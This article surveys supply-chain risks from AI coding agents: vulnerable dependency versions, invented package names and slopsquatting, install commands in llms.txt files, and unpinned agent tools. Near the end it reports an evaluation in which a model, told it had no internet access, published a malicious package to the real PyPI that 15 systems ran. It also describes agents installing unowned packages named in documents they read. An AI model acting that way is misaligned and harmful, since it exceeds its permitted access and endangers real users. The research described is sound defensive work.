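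Comparing the two texts wouldn't settle that dispute, because a model can paraphrase a program, changing the words while keeping the structure and behaviour. A tool that looks for matching text could therefore miss a rewrite closely based on the original. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) had five agents produce 69 rewrites of six copyleft projects and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

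None of this shows how often agents reproduce library code in everyday work. Most memorization studies used short completions from older models, and chardet's maintainer set out to replace a whole library. A forty-line cache is so standard that any two versions will look alike, and I doubt anyone would sue over one.

Repeated flaws seem a more practical worry than licences. A model that reproduces a library function may reproduce an old bug in it, and scanners that match package names won't connect the copy to the bug's advisory. A model can also repeat flaws of its own. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) starts from the possibility that a model repeatedly writes features such as logins and file uploads from the same insecure templates. An attacker who knew the templates could guess an app's weak points from what it does, without seeing its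 code. One advisory can reach thousands of apps that share a flawed package, but a flawed template has no package name to list in an advisory.

### Fewer suppliers, more code that nobody tracks

There is a good case for writing more code and importing less. The left-pad incident, for example, would not have affected people who had written the package's few lines themselves. Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, used language models to help rewrite 44 Python modules, most of them modelled on a popular package, using only Python's standard library. Replacing the originals removed 88 transitive packages maintained by 128 PyPI accounts, any of which could have published a faulty or malicious update. About two-thirds of the replacements ran at least half as fast as the originals, and some were many times faster because they left out features that most programs never use.

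The replacements did badly where the original relied on fast compiled code, as in image processing, where one module was 7 to 45 times slower. The developers also took far more care than a request to "add caching" involves. They tested each module against the original library, and for the larger ones they had to guide the model's design before it became productive. Each finished module has a version number in its header, and a command fetches updates, so the developers track their own code much as a registry tracks a package. An agent could put a similar header on a generated cache with almost no extra work.

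Without that care, a replacement can look finished when it isn't. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents rebuilt five very small Python libraries from written instructions alone. Most of the rebuilt libraries compiled, but only 13% of those by GPT-5.4 passed all of the original tests, and none of those by the smaller model Gemma 4 did. This is a harsh standard, because the agents couldn't see the original code and an app rarely needs everything a library does. Still, a developer who imports a library benefits from the tests its maintainers have collected over the years.

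Agents can also duplicate code within a project. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that agents often rewrote functions that the repository already contained, including some they had written themselves a few steps earlier, and the tests could still pass. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people. The agents' code contained more duplicates that did the same job but were written differently, yet reviewers were less negative about the agents' code. An app could have two home-made caches, and someone who fixed a bug in one might not know about the other.

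When an agent writes code itself instead of using a package, the risk depends on what the code does. A fault in a cache usually means stale data, while a fault in a login can expose every account. Amplifying advises developers that a home-made cache is fine but that home-made login code deserves a second look. Developers may need to take that second look often, since Amplifying found that Fable 5 wrote the code itself in 64% of its login answers and Opus 4.6 did so in 81% of its answers about user permissions.

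## What agents add in real projects, and how safe the versions are

Amplifying's tests of agents used small new projects. To see what agents do in established ones, researchers have used AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe the collection in *AIDev*, along with a more detailed subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars each. The GitHub studies below all use that subset.

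The sample is lopsided, with 21,799 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and only 459 from Claude Code, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) dates the collection from 24 December 2024 to 4 August 2025, so even the latest pull requests come from agents of 16 months ago.

### Did agents add 2,000 dependencies or 24,000?

Two teams counted the dependencies that agents added in this subset and got very different totals. Lukas Twist and Jie Zhang, in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found 2,128 additions, in only 345 of 26,760 pull requests (1.3%). Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, found 53,277 dependency changes in the full 33,596 pull requests. Of those changes, 45.0% were additions, 25.5% were version updates and 29.5%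 were removals. That is about 24,000 additions, eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found.

Twist and Zhang covered four languages, treating JavaScript and the closely related TypeScript as one, while Singla and colleagues covered seven registries. Both teams worked from manifests, so neither counted transitive dependencies.

The choice of languages can't explain most of the gap, because JavaScript was in both studies and 71.8% of the changes that Singla and colleagues extracted were in npm. That share may include changes by humans, but if it holds for the agents' additions, agents added roughly 17,000 npm dependencies, compared with the 95 that Twist and Zhang found.

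The 95 looks like the weaker number. Here are their results by language:

| Language | Pull requests | Pull requests adding dependencies | Dependencies added | Average per adding pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 7,480 | 9 (0.1%) | 95 | 10.6 |
| Go | 10,107 | 16 (0.2%) | 203 | 12.7 |
| Python | 7,190 | 200 (2.8%) | 1,237 | 6.2 |
| C# | 1,983 | 120 (6.1%) | 593 | 4.9 |

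JavaScript programmers are known for using many small packages, so it would be strange if agents added them less often in JavaScript than in any other language. The few JavaScript and Go pull requests that did add dependencies added more than ten each, which is typical of a brand-new project. The most common additions in JavaScript were TypeScript and the build tool Vite, which people usually install at the start of a project.

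The file formats may explain this. Twist and Zhang searched the added lines of each manifest for text that looked like a dependency. In Python's `requirements.txt`, nearly every line is a dependency, and in a C# project file, the dependency line contains "PackageReference". But when an agent adds login-kit to an existing `package.json`, the only new line is `"login-kit": "^4.2.3"`, which has the same form as a line like `"version": "1.0.0"`. The "dependencies" heading is further up, in an unchanged part of the file. Go's manifests often group dependencies under a heading too. A search that relied on the heading would find dependencies in new files but miss those added to existing ones.

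This is only a guess, but anyone could test it by running Twist and Zhang's published code on a manifest that gains a single line. They checked 100 sets of changes per language by hand, but if additions are as rare as they report, a random hundred JavaScript examples would probably have contained none.

The count of 24,000 could also be too high. AIDev stores changes by commit (one saved step in the work), and a pull request can contain many commits. Suppose an agent adds a package, changes its version in the next commit and then removes it. Counting by commit gives three changes, but comparing the start and end of the pull request gives none. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* combined each file's changes across commits first. Singla and colleagues say they compared each manifest before and after the change, but it is unclear whether they also combined commits. The counting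 method could matter more for agents than for people. Based on the totals in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), merged pull requests average about 18 commits for agents and fewer than five for humans, although a few enormous pull requests may be raising the agents' average.

Without npm, the gap shrinks to very roughly 6,800 additions against 2,000. The extra registries must account for some of this remaining gap, but the rest is unexplained. The 1.3% figure is probably too low, at least for JavaScript. But the 24,000 additions can't replace it, because one pull request that sets up a new project may add dozens of packages, while a thousand others may add none.

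Twist and Zhang also credit agents with good habits, since 75% of the added dependencies came with a version or a range. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes JavaScript and Go, where the share was 100% but the manifest format expects a version and the installer normally writes it. The share was 82.5% for Python, where leaving the version out is easy, so agents do seem to have been reasonably careful there. It was 46.9% for C#, though C# projects can keep version numbers in a separate shared file.

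Many of these dependencies never reached the finished software. Maintainers merged 57.4% of the pull requests that added dependencies, compared with 72.5% of all the agents' pull requests in the study.

### Known vulnerabilities in the chosen versions

Singla and colleagues looked up every version that a pull request added or updated to in a database of advisories. They counted an advisory only if it had come out before the pull request, so whoever chose the version could in principle have known about the problem. They did the same for 6,618 pull requests by humans, also from AIDev. The last row below is worked out from their counts:

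| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Versions added or updated to | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable versions with a patched release available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Vulnerable versions that needed a major upgrade | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
| Vulnerable versions removed or replaced | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (removed minus introduced) | –98 | +1,316 |
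| Vulnerable versions introduced per 100 pull requests | 2.8 | 10.0 |

Versions chosen by agents were vulnerable one and a half times as often as those chosen by humans. The difference was in security advisories rated below critical. One version can match several advisories, and agents' choices matched 629 rated high, while humans' choices matched 284. Both had about 0.8 critical advisories per 100 versions (290 in total for agents and 305 for humans).

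The figures for major upgrades are more worrying than the headline rate. A major upgrade changes the first number of the version, say from 4.2.3 to 5.0.0, and usually means that developers' own code may stop working. In 0.9% of cases, agents chose a version that only a major upgrade could fix. Humans did so in 0.2% of cases, so the agents' rate was about four times as high.

The type of upgrade also affects whether the vulnerable version is ever installed. If the manifest lists `^4.2.3` and the fix is in 4.2.4, the first install will normally fetch the fixed version. Singla and colleagues took their versions from manifests, so some of the 924 may have existed only as the lower end of a range. But if the fix arrives in 5.0.0, which that range excludes, somebody has to know the upgrade is needed and decide to make it.

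Agents removed or replaced 826 vulnerable dependency versions and introduced 924, a net increase of 98. Humans removed three times as many as they introduced. The definitions are a little harsh, because moving from a version with five known vulnerabilities to a version with one counts as introducing a vulnerable version, even though it also gets rid of a worse one.

### Why humans look worse per pull request

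Humans introduced about 10 vulnerable versions per 100 pull requests and agents about 2.8, so on this measure it is the humans who look careless. Both comparisons use the same 924 and 659 vulnerable versions. They come out in opposite directions because the human pull requests changed far more dependencies:

```
agents:  1.12 versions per pull request × 2.46% vulnerable =  2.8 per 100
humans:  6.06 versions per pull request × 1.64% vulnerable = 10.0 per 100
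```

Humans added or updated more than five times as many versions per pull request, which easily outweighed their better choices. (The last column is not the percentage of pull requests with a problem, since one pull request can bring in several vulnerable versions.)

The rate per version better measures how well someone chooses. The rate per pull request is more useful to a reviewer who wants to know how much risk to expect in the next one, but it will mislead a team whose agents open ten times as many pull requests as its people used to.

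Neither rate comes from a controlled comparison of agents and humans doing the same jobs in the same projects. A team might give small tasks to its agents and do the big yearly dependency upgrade itself. The upgrade would put hundreds of versions into one human pull request. Nearly all of them would be recent, which would lower the humans' share of vulnerable versions, and they would replace many old vulnerable ones. This division of labour could produce every difference described so far, even if the agents would have done the upgrade just as well.

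Singla and colleagues warn that the humans and agents may have had different tasks, so they treat the human figures as context. There is some sign of this difference in the size of the pull requests. A quarter of the human ones added at least 534 lines, compared with 254 for agents, although the medians were close.

The agents also differ from one another. Codex opened 65% of the agents' pull requests but made only 23.6% of their dependency changes. That works out to about 0.6 changes per pull request for Codex and between 3.1 and 3.7 for each of the other four agents. The figure of 2.8 vulnerable versions per 100 pull requests is therefore low largely because most Codex pull requests did not change dependencies. This may be due to the work people gave Codex.

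The vulnerability rates are probably too low for both groups. The researchers treated any manifest they couldn't reliably read as having no dependency changes, and they did not count vulnerable packages that were only indirect dependencies. However, the counts include pull requests that maintainers never merged.

Even at a rate of 2.46%, a project with many dependencies may well include a vulnerable version. If each version independently had that chance of being vulnerable, a project with 65 dependencies would have an 80% chance of including at least one vulnerable version. At the human rate of 1.64%, the chance would still be about 66%.

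### Where "one in five is safe" comes from

Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, reported much worse results. In *State of Dependency Management 2025*, Plate and Compagna (2025) reported that 49% of the dependency versions that AI coding agents imported had known vulnerabilities and another 34% did not exist. Only about one in five was safe, meaning neither invented nor vulnerable, as Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* explains. The share of vulnerable versions is twenty times what Singla and colleagues found on GitHub.

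The two numbers come from different stages of the work. Endor Labs tested what models suggested, while Singla and colleagues looked at what reached a pull request. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber describes the Endor Labs experiment, which used the coding agent Cursor to test three models, with and without extra tools, on packages for Python, JavaScript, Java and .NET. The safe share of suggestions was one in five without the tools and 57% with them.

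An agent working on a real project nearly always has at least one such tool, the package installer. If the agent asks for a version that doesn't exist, the installer returns an error and the agent has to try something else, so few invented versions should reach a pull request. If the agent just runs `npm install login-kit`, the registry normally supplies the latest release, so the model doesn't need to remember a version number.

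Agents don't always use the tools available to them. Henrik Plate, who led the Endor Labs research, said on the Modern CTO podcast, in *The AI Coding Arms Race is Transforming Software*, that the models often failed to call the tools he had given them, even after he told them to in capital letters.

A later experiment shows how much the result depends on making a model write version numbers from memory. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and did not let them look anything up. In one version of the test, the models had to write a version number in a comment next to each library they imported. In the other, they wrote a `requirements.txt` file alongside the code and could leave version numbers out. When they did, the researchers assumed that the installer would fetch the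 latest release.

Letting the models leave out version numbers made their answers safer. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries in the comments and 6% in the files. Its answers included at least one vulnerable version 46.2% of the time with comments and 28.1% with files. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 50.5% and 33.8%.

The versions that the models gave from memory were old, typically released 9 to 31 months before their training data ended. Models trained on years of code will have seen older releases far more often. Different models also tended to pick the same versions, and 43% of the version numbers they gave for NumPy were 1.24.3. At least 72% of the vulnerabilities in these versions were public before the training cutoff, so the models could have learned about them. A preference for old releases could explain why the agents on GitHub so often picked versions that needed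 a major upgrade, though the GitHub data can't confirm it.

These percentages are too high to apply to ordinary projects, because Wang and colleagues used only libraries with at least one vulnerability on record. The models' choices also didn't cause all of the vulnerabilities. In the files, GPT-5.4 gave only about 176 version numbers, but 281 of its answers contained a vulnerable version. So at least 105 of those answers gave no version number, and the vulnerability was in the latest release of a library. Either the library had no fix yet or the vulnerability database was wrong about it.

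Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version limits from an outside source helped a lot. Endor Labs also saw an improvement when it gave agents tools.

"One in five" is a poor estimate of how much of an agent's finished work is safe, though it may well be a fair description of how badly some 2025 models remembered version numbers. Many of the vulnerable versions may also be harmless in practice. Endor Labs' own head of product, Amod Gupta, said in the same podcast that at least 90% of vulnerabilities in open source packages are in code that the application doesn't use.

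### Newer models and agents

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between agents and humans using pull requests from 2026. The newer studies mostly test how agents or models upgrade packages that a project already has.

Sonatype, which sells dependency data and security tools, took the direct dependencies of real company applications and asked GPT-5 which version of each to move to. Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* reports that 27.76% of the 36,870 recommendations named versions that did not exist. Like Endor Labs' test, the study tested a model that couldn't check the registry. In March 2026, Sonatype extended the study to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and its *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* still calls AI models "structurally weak at dependency decisions". Sonatype has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells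 the information the models lack, but the conclusion is in line with what Wang and colleagues found.

When an upgrade breaks a project's code, an agent has to repair the code as well as choose the right version. *Update from Hell* (2026) describes a benchmark of 203 such upgrades, in which agents had to change the manifest or lockfile and then fix the code. As in real work, they could download packages and read the documentation. The researchers tested ten combinations of agent and model, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. On 65 of the tasks (32%), none of the ten ever succeeded. The tasks were meant to be difficult, so agents probably fail much less often on everyday updates. But fixing the vulnerable versions that agents picked on GitHub often required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break code.

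*VulnBump* (October 2026) comes closer to a controlled test of how much outside information helps. It gives three agents the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the same limit of 110 turns to fix vulnerable dependencies in real projects without breaking the build or the tests. Claude Code is told which vulnerabilities to fix but has to find a safe version itself. Another agent, from the security company Snyk, can use Snyk's vulnerability data. For comparison, the researchers also apply Snyk's recommended version without using a model or changing the project's code. If that works as well as an agent does, the project needed only the right version number.

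## Package names that do not exist or that nobody owns

An agent that asks for a version that doesn't exist gets an error from the installer. The same happens with a package that doesn't exist, but only until somebody publishes one under that name.

Suppose the agent building the login page runs `npm install login-kit-react` because a React edition of login-kit would probably have that name, but nobody has ever published such a package. The installation fails, the agent tries something else, and no harm is done. But a stranger who noticed that agents keep trying to install login-kit-react could publish a package under that name. The same command would then succeed, because the installer accepts whatever package the registry has under that exact name. The stranger's code could then run on the developer's computer, in some cases during installation.

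Anyone with an email address can upload a package to npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). When a model makes up a package name, researchers call it a hallucinated package, and registering such a name as a trap is called slopsquatting. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It is modelled on typosquatting, an older trick that relies on typing mistakes.

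Models had repeatedly generated instructions to install `huggingface-cli`, but the tool people wanted, from the AI company Hugging Face, came with a package called `huggingface_hub`. In 2024, Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under the wrong name as a test. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

### How often models invent names

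Most later work starts from a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. The figures below come from the fourth version of the study, published in November:

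| Model | Invented, % of Python mentions | Invented, % of JavaScript mentions | Invented, % of all mentions | % of responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 | 2.15 |

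GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by mentions and best by responses, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the commercial ones.

Earlier versions of the study put the range at 4.62% to 6.10%. They checked each name against a 2025 package list, so a package published after the list was made counted as invented. For the new version, Churilov looked up every name in the live registries, using two methods per registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if no package by that name existed when the model wrote it.

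The largest correction involved Python packages that have one name for installing and another for use in code. Developers install `opencv-python`, for example, but write `import cv2`. The earlier versions had counted some correct import lines like this as invented packages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections reduced the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were import names of real packages. Some rarer mismatches probably remain in the count.

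The best commercial models may not have improved since 2024. The new range looks slightly better than the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%, but Churilov extracted names the same way as the 2024 study and then removed as many of that method's known false alarms as possible. The 2024 figures have not been corrected in this way. With the old method, the 2026 models scored between 4.6% and 6.1%.

Churilov did not test agents that can look names up, and none of the five models tested is still its maker's newest. An agent that searches the registry should invent fewer names, and one that gets an error can correct itself. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, which examines Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, concludes that live checks reduce the number of invented packages but do not eliminate them. The rates in the table therefore measure how often models invent package names when working from memory, and are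 probably much higher than the share of an agent's installs that go wrong.

How often a model invents package names also depends on the kind of request. In Churilov's data, questions that people had asked on Stack Overflow led to fewer invented names than questions written by a language model. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a detector that flagged suspicious packages and made the model try again. The model eventually produced an answer that passed on all 20 routine data engineering tasks, but it failed 73% of the time on the prompts most likely to make it invent a package.

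### How many of the names somebody registers

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or about 42%. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. Finding the names is also inexpensive, as Churilov puts the cost of querying the models at about $1,160.

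Some of the names are unavailable, though. Some npm names begin with an organization's prefix, such as `@ember/`, and only that organization can publish under it. PyPI also prohibits certain names and treats some spellings as the same name. When Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, they found that an outsider could register 41 of the PyPI names and 12 of the 18 npm names.

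Churilov then published the list by accident. It was public from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which allowed a test of whether publication attracted attackers. During that time, people registered one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). The groups were small, so the comparison could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

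Most of the 25 registrations may have been innocent. One of the packages contained malware, which npm removed. The one from the published list was empty, and so was another, whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

At least 23 more of the names the models suggested had been used for malicious packages that the registries had already removed. npm now holds 13 of the 23 with placeholder packages. It isn't known whether the attackers got any of these names from a model, and some may have been ordinary typosquats.

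Attackers seem to have made little use of the opportunity so far. They may find it easier to trick people in other ways, or to add malicious code to a new version of a genuine package.

### Names that come from a document

An agent can also install the wrong package by following instructions correctly. Many websites now publish `llms.txt`, a summary of the site for AI models and agents, sometimes with a longer file, `llms-full.txt`. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024, and Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files. On a software company's site, the file may include commands for installing the company's product.

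Researchers at an Israeli startup collected 8,265 of these files from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports that they found at least one unregistered package or web domain in 120 of the files, each on a different site. It also reports 227 install commands pointing to such names. At least one other misconfigured site was already sending visitors to live malware.

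The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. A computer at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, followed by a few dozen more at other large companies and startups. The packages also sent back the names of the programs that had started the installation, which included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

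The results show that agents do follow such instructions on company computers, but they don't show how often. Nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing, or how many of the installs a person had approved. Most `llms.txt` files may never be read. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* puts the share at 97%, although agents have more reason to read a toolmaker's documentation than the average website's.

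This problem could persist even if models stopped inventing names, because in these cases the agent copies the name from what looks like the best possible source. In one case, the command was in the company Clerk's own instruction file. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes the researchers as writing, "The only thing missing was the name in the registry." A file can also be correct when it is written and become dangerous later, if the owner of a package or domain gives it up and somebody else claims it.

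Invented names can also get into documents. The security company Aikido describes a made-up package name that spread as people copied agent skills from one project to another. The skills included an instruction to run the package with `npx`, which downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. None of the projects was major, and Aikido's researcher registered the name before anyone could misuse it.

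In one case, an AI model registered the missing name. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude found a document with instructions for the company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic initially reported that Claude had believed the registry was part of the simulation, but later concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and that it had disregarded clear evidence to the contrary.

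Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to examine them. Download counts for a trap package, such as Lanyado's 30,000, may therefore include many downloads that were not caused by a model's error. PyPI's security systems removed Claude's package within the hour, but the researchers' harmless packages had reached a Fortune 500 company in about the same time.

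### A real package can still be the wrong one

A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files in Python might be told to run `pip install tabula`. The command succeeds, but it installs an unrelated program that draws tables in plain text and was last updated in November 2012. The developer needed `tabula-py`. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI.

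The manifest would list tabula, so the software's owner could easily find the name and version, but might still believe it was the PDF package. A vulnerability scanner would probably report nothing. Running the code would usually expose the mistake, because an unrelated package lacks the functions the agent is trying to call. But an attacker could include a working copy of the genuine library, and then the agent's tests would pass.

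It is unclear how common such mix-ups are. Raj and Sahu report that half of the 179 package names their detector flagged were already on PyPI. They describe these as squats or poor-quality lookalikes, but had no evidence that the packages were malicious. Many of the flags may have been false alarms of the kind that Churilov corrected, because the detector also reads import lines, where a correct name can differ from the package's name on PyPI. For example, `import PIL` is the correct way to use the image library Pillow, and `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flagged names on PyPI. Another 18 flags were for faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage, also the correct import names of well-known libraries. Code with these imports is fine, but an agent that turned an import name into an install command could get the wrong package.

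Raj and Sahu's detector relies mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to a GitHub repository. This is better than checking only that the package exists, but an attacker can add a GitHub link in a minute. Age isn't a reliable sign either, since the unrelated tabula is 14 years old. A more useful check is to look up the package name that the library's developers give on its official website or in its repository. Even that would have failed for the companies whose own documentation named a package they didn't own.

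### What could stop a wrong name

Checking that a package exists just before installing it is standard advice that adds little protection, because installation already fails if the name is unregistered, and the check passes once an attacker has registered it. An existence check is more useful for names that someone writes down now and an agent will install later. The owners of the 120 sites could have found the unregistered names by checking their own documentation, and a team could check its agents' instruction files the same way.

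Registries can also reserve the names that models invent most often. Blocking Churilov's 104 names would have covered about 42% of the mentions, and some of these names are already unavailable. The remaining mentions are spread over more than 2,000 names. The list would also need regular updates, because new models may invent different names. Honest projects could no longer use the reserved names.

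Attempts to make models invent fewer packages have had mixed results. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Asking CodeLlama to check its own answers reduced its rate of invented packages only from 26.28% to 25.51%. Giving DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B a selection of real package names reduced its rate from 16.14% to 12.24%. Further training brought the rate as low as 2.66% in some models, but could make them worse at programming.

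PackMonitor, their own method, makes it impossible for a model to write an install command with a package name that isn't on an approved list. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from many candidates. When PackMonitor detects the start of an install command, it removes every candidate that could not lead to a listed name. Suppose the list contains `login-kit` but no longer name that starts the same way. A model that has written `npm install login-kit` can't add `-react`, so it must end the name there and gets the right package.

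In tests on five models, Liu and colleagues found that PackMonitor reduced the rate of invented packages to zero and delayed each response by only 0.05 to 0.3 seconds. The rate is zero by design, because PackMonitor lets the model write only real package names, but the model can still choose the wrong package. If the model had started with `react-login-`, PackMonitor would have made it finish with some real name that begins that way, whatever that package does. The wrong package could then install successfully, where an invented name would have produced a harmless error message.

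PackMonitor also has to run inside the system that generates the text. People who run open models can install it themselves, but users of Claude or GPT would have to wait for Anthropic or OpenAI to add something similar. Because it acts only on install commands, an agent could presumably still write an invented package name into a manifest.

The protection PackMonitor gives depends mainly on the list. A current copy of the whole registry would include a stranger's package as soon as the stranger published it. An older copy would leave it out, along with every genuine package published since. A release-age delay, which refuses packages that are too new, has much the same effect. The list could also be a company's allowlist of approved packages, but then somebody has to decide what belongs on it.

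## The agent's own tools and the settings it chooses

An allowlist usually covers the packages that go into an application. But the agent that builds the login page also uses its own tools, and much of their code was written by strangers too. These tools normally stay out of the finished app, but they run on the developer's computer, often with access to the same files and passwords. The app also depends on settings, such as the rules for who can read its database, and these settings have no package name or version number.

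### What an agent works with

People who study agents call the files and tools around a model its harness. In Claude Code, the main parts are these, and other agents have similar ones:

| Component | Where someone declares it | When it takes effect | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` in the project | The agent reads it when a session starts | Anyone who reads the project's files |
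| Skill | A folder containing a `SKILL.md` file | When the user calls it, or the agent decides that it fits the task | Whoever installed it, perhaps only its description |
| Hook | The agent's settings file | At a set moment, such as after every edit | Whoever wrote it, and reviewers if it is in a pull request |
| MCP server | `.mcp.json` in the project, or the user's own settings | Usually when a session starts | Whoever first approved it |
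| Editor extension | The developer's editor, usually not the project | When the editor opens or needs it | That developer, who may not notice updates |
| Permission list | The agent's settings file | Whenever the agent wants to run a command | Whoever wrote it or clicked "always allow" |

A hook is a command that runs automatically, for example to tidy the code after each edit. A permission list contains the commands that the agent may run without asking. Developers can keep most of these components in their home folder instead of the project, and then their colleagues don't see them.

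Even within the project, almost nobody reviews settings files that can run commands, according to *Config Files That Run Code*, a June 2026 article by SafeDep, a company that sells security tools. Some of these files run a command as soon as a developer opens the folder or starts an agent, usually after a single prompt asking whether to trust the project.

SafeDep's example is Miasma, a self-spreading program that affected 121 repositories. In one of them, a change titled "chore: update dependencies" added six files. Five only served to start the sixth, which stole passwords and keys. The developers' own tools would run the file, so the attacker didn't need to add a malicious package.

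### Tools without a fixed version

Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 3,171 public GitHub repositories containing agent equipment, using scans from September 2026. They classed 2,660 of them as setups, each of which combined at least two kinds of component, and the other 511 as collections of skills. The median setup had six components and the largest had 500. They looked for three kinds of risky declaration in the setups:

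| Declaration | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Skill that preapproves broad use of tools | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |

Some setups had more than one of these, and 409 (15.4%) had at least one.

An MCP declaration without a fixed version, which programmers call unpinned, typically contains a command like this:

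```
npx -y @scope/server
```

The command downloads the package `@scope/server` from npm and runs it, and `-y` skips the installation prompt. Because the line gives no version, npm normally supplies the latest one, although `npx` can also reuse a copy already on the computer. Two colleagues with identical project files may therefore run different code. Changing the name to `@scope/server@1.4.2` would pin the version.

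The lockfile records which version of login-kit is installed. An MCP server that starts this way usually has no lockfile entry, so a month later it may be impossible to tell which version the agent used on a given day. Pinning the server's version does not necessarily pin the versions of its dependencies. However, an unpinned server can receive security fixes without anyone remembering to update it.

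Broad permissions are easy to overlook because the settings that grant them look harmless. `Bash(python:*)` names only one program, but it lets the agent run any Python code without asking, and Python code can do nearly everything the user can. Preapproval in a skill is more limited. In Claude Code, it ends when the user sends their next message, and any rules that forbid a command or require the agent to ask first still apply.

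The researchers misread some permissions. They first counted broad permission to use `find`, a program that searches for files, as a finding because `find` can also run other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, the permission doesn't cover that use, so they had to remove 62 findings. A separate program they had written to check the scanner contained the same mistake. If specialists can misjudge what a permission allows, a developer who approves one in the middle of a task probably can too.

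The percentages describe this sample better than they do agent users in general. Kapner and colleagues found repositories through GitHub topics, curated lists, plugin marketplaces and mentions of configuration files, which favours people who advertise their agent tools. They also left out 1,633 repositories that had only instruction files and 1,322 others with very little equipment. Including them would lower the 9.8%, though not necessarily the 24.5%. Private company setups could be better or worse, and a scan of public repositories misses whatever developers keep in their home folders.

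The study also measured only what the files declared. The researchers didn't check whether anyone had started a server, whether a company's policy overruled a permission, or whether any of this had caused harm.

### Trusted tools that changed

On 29 October 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the extension marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. The copies were available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. Those users had chosen a genuine extension from a well-known company. The attacker had changed only the copies that Cursor stored for delivery. Neither Anthropic nor Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, had published anything malicious.

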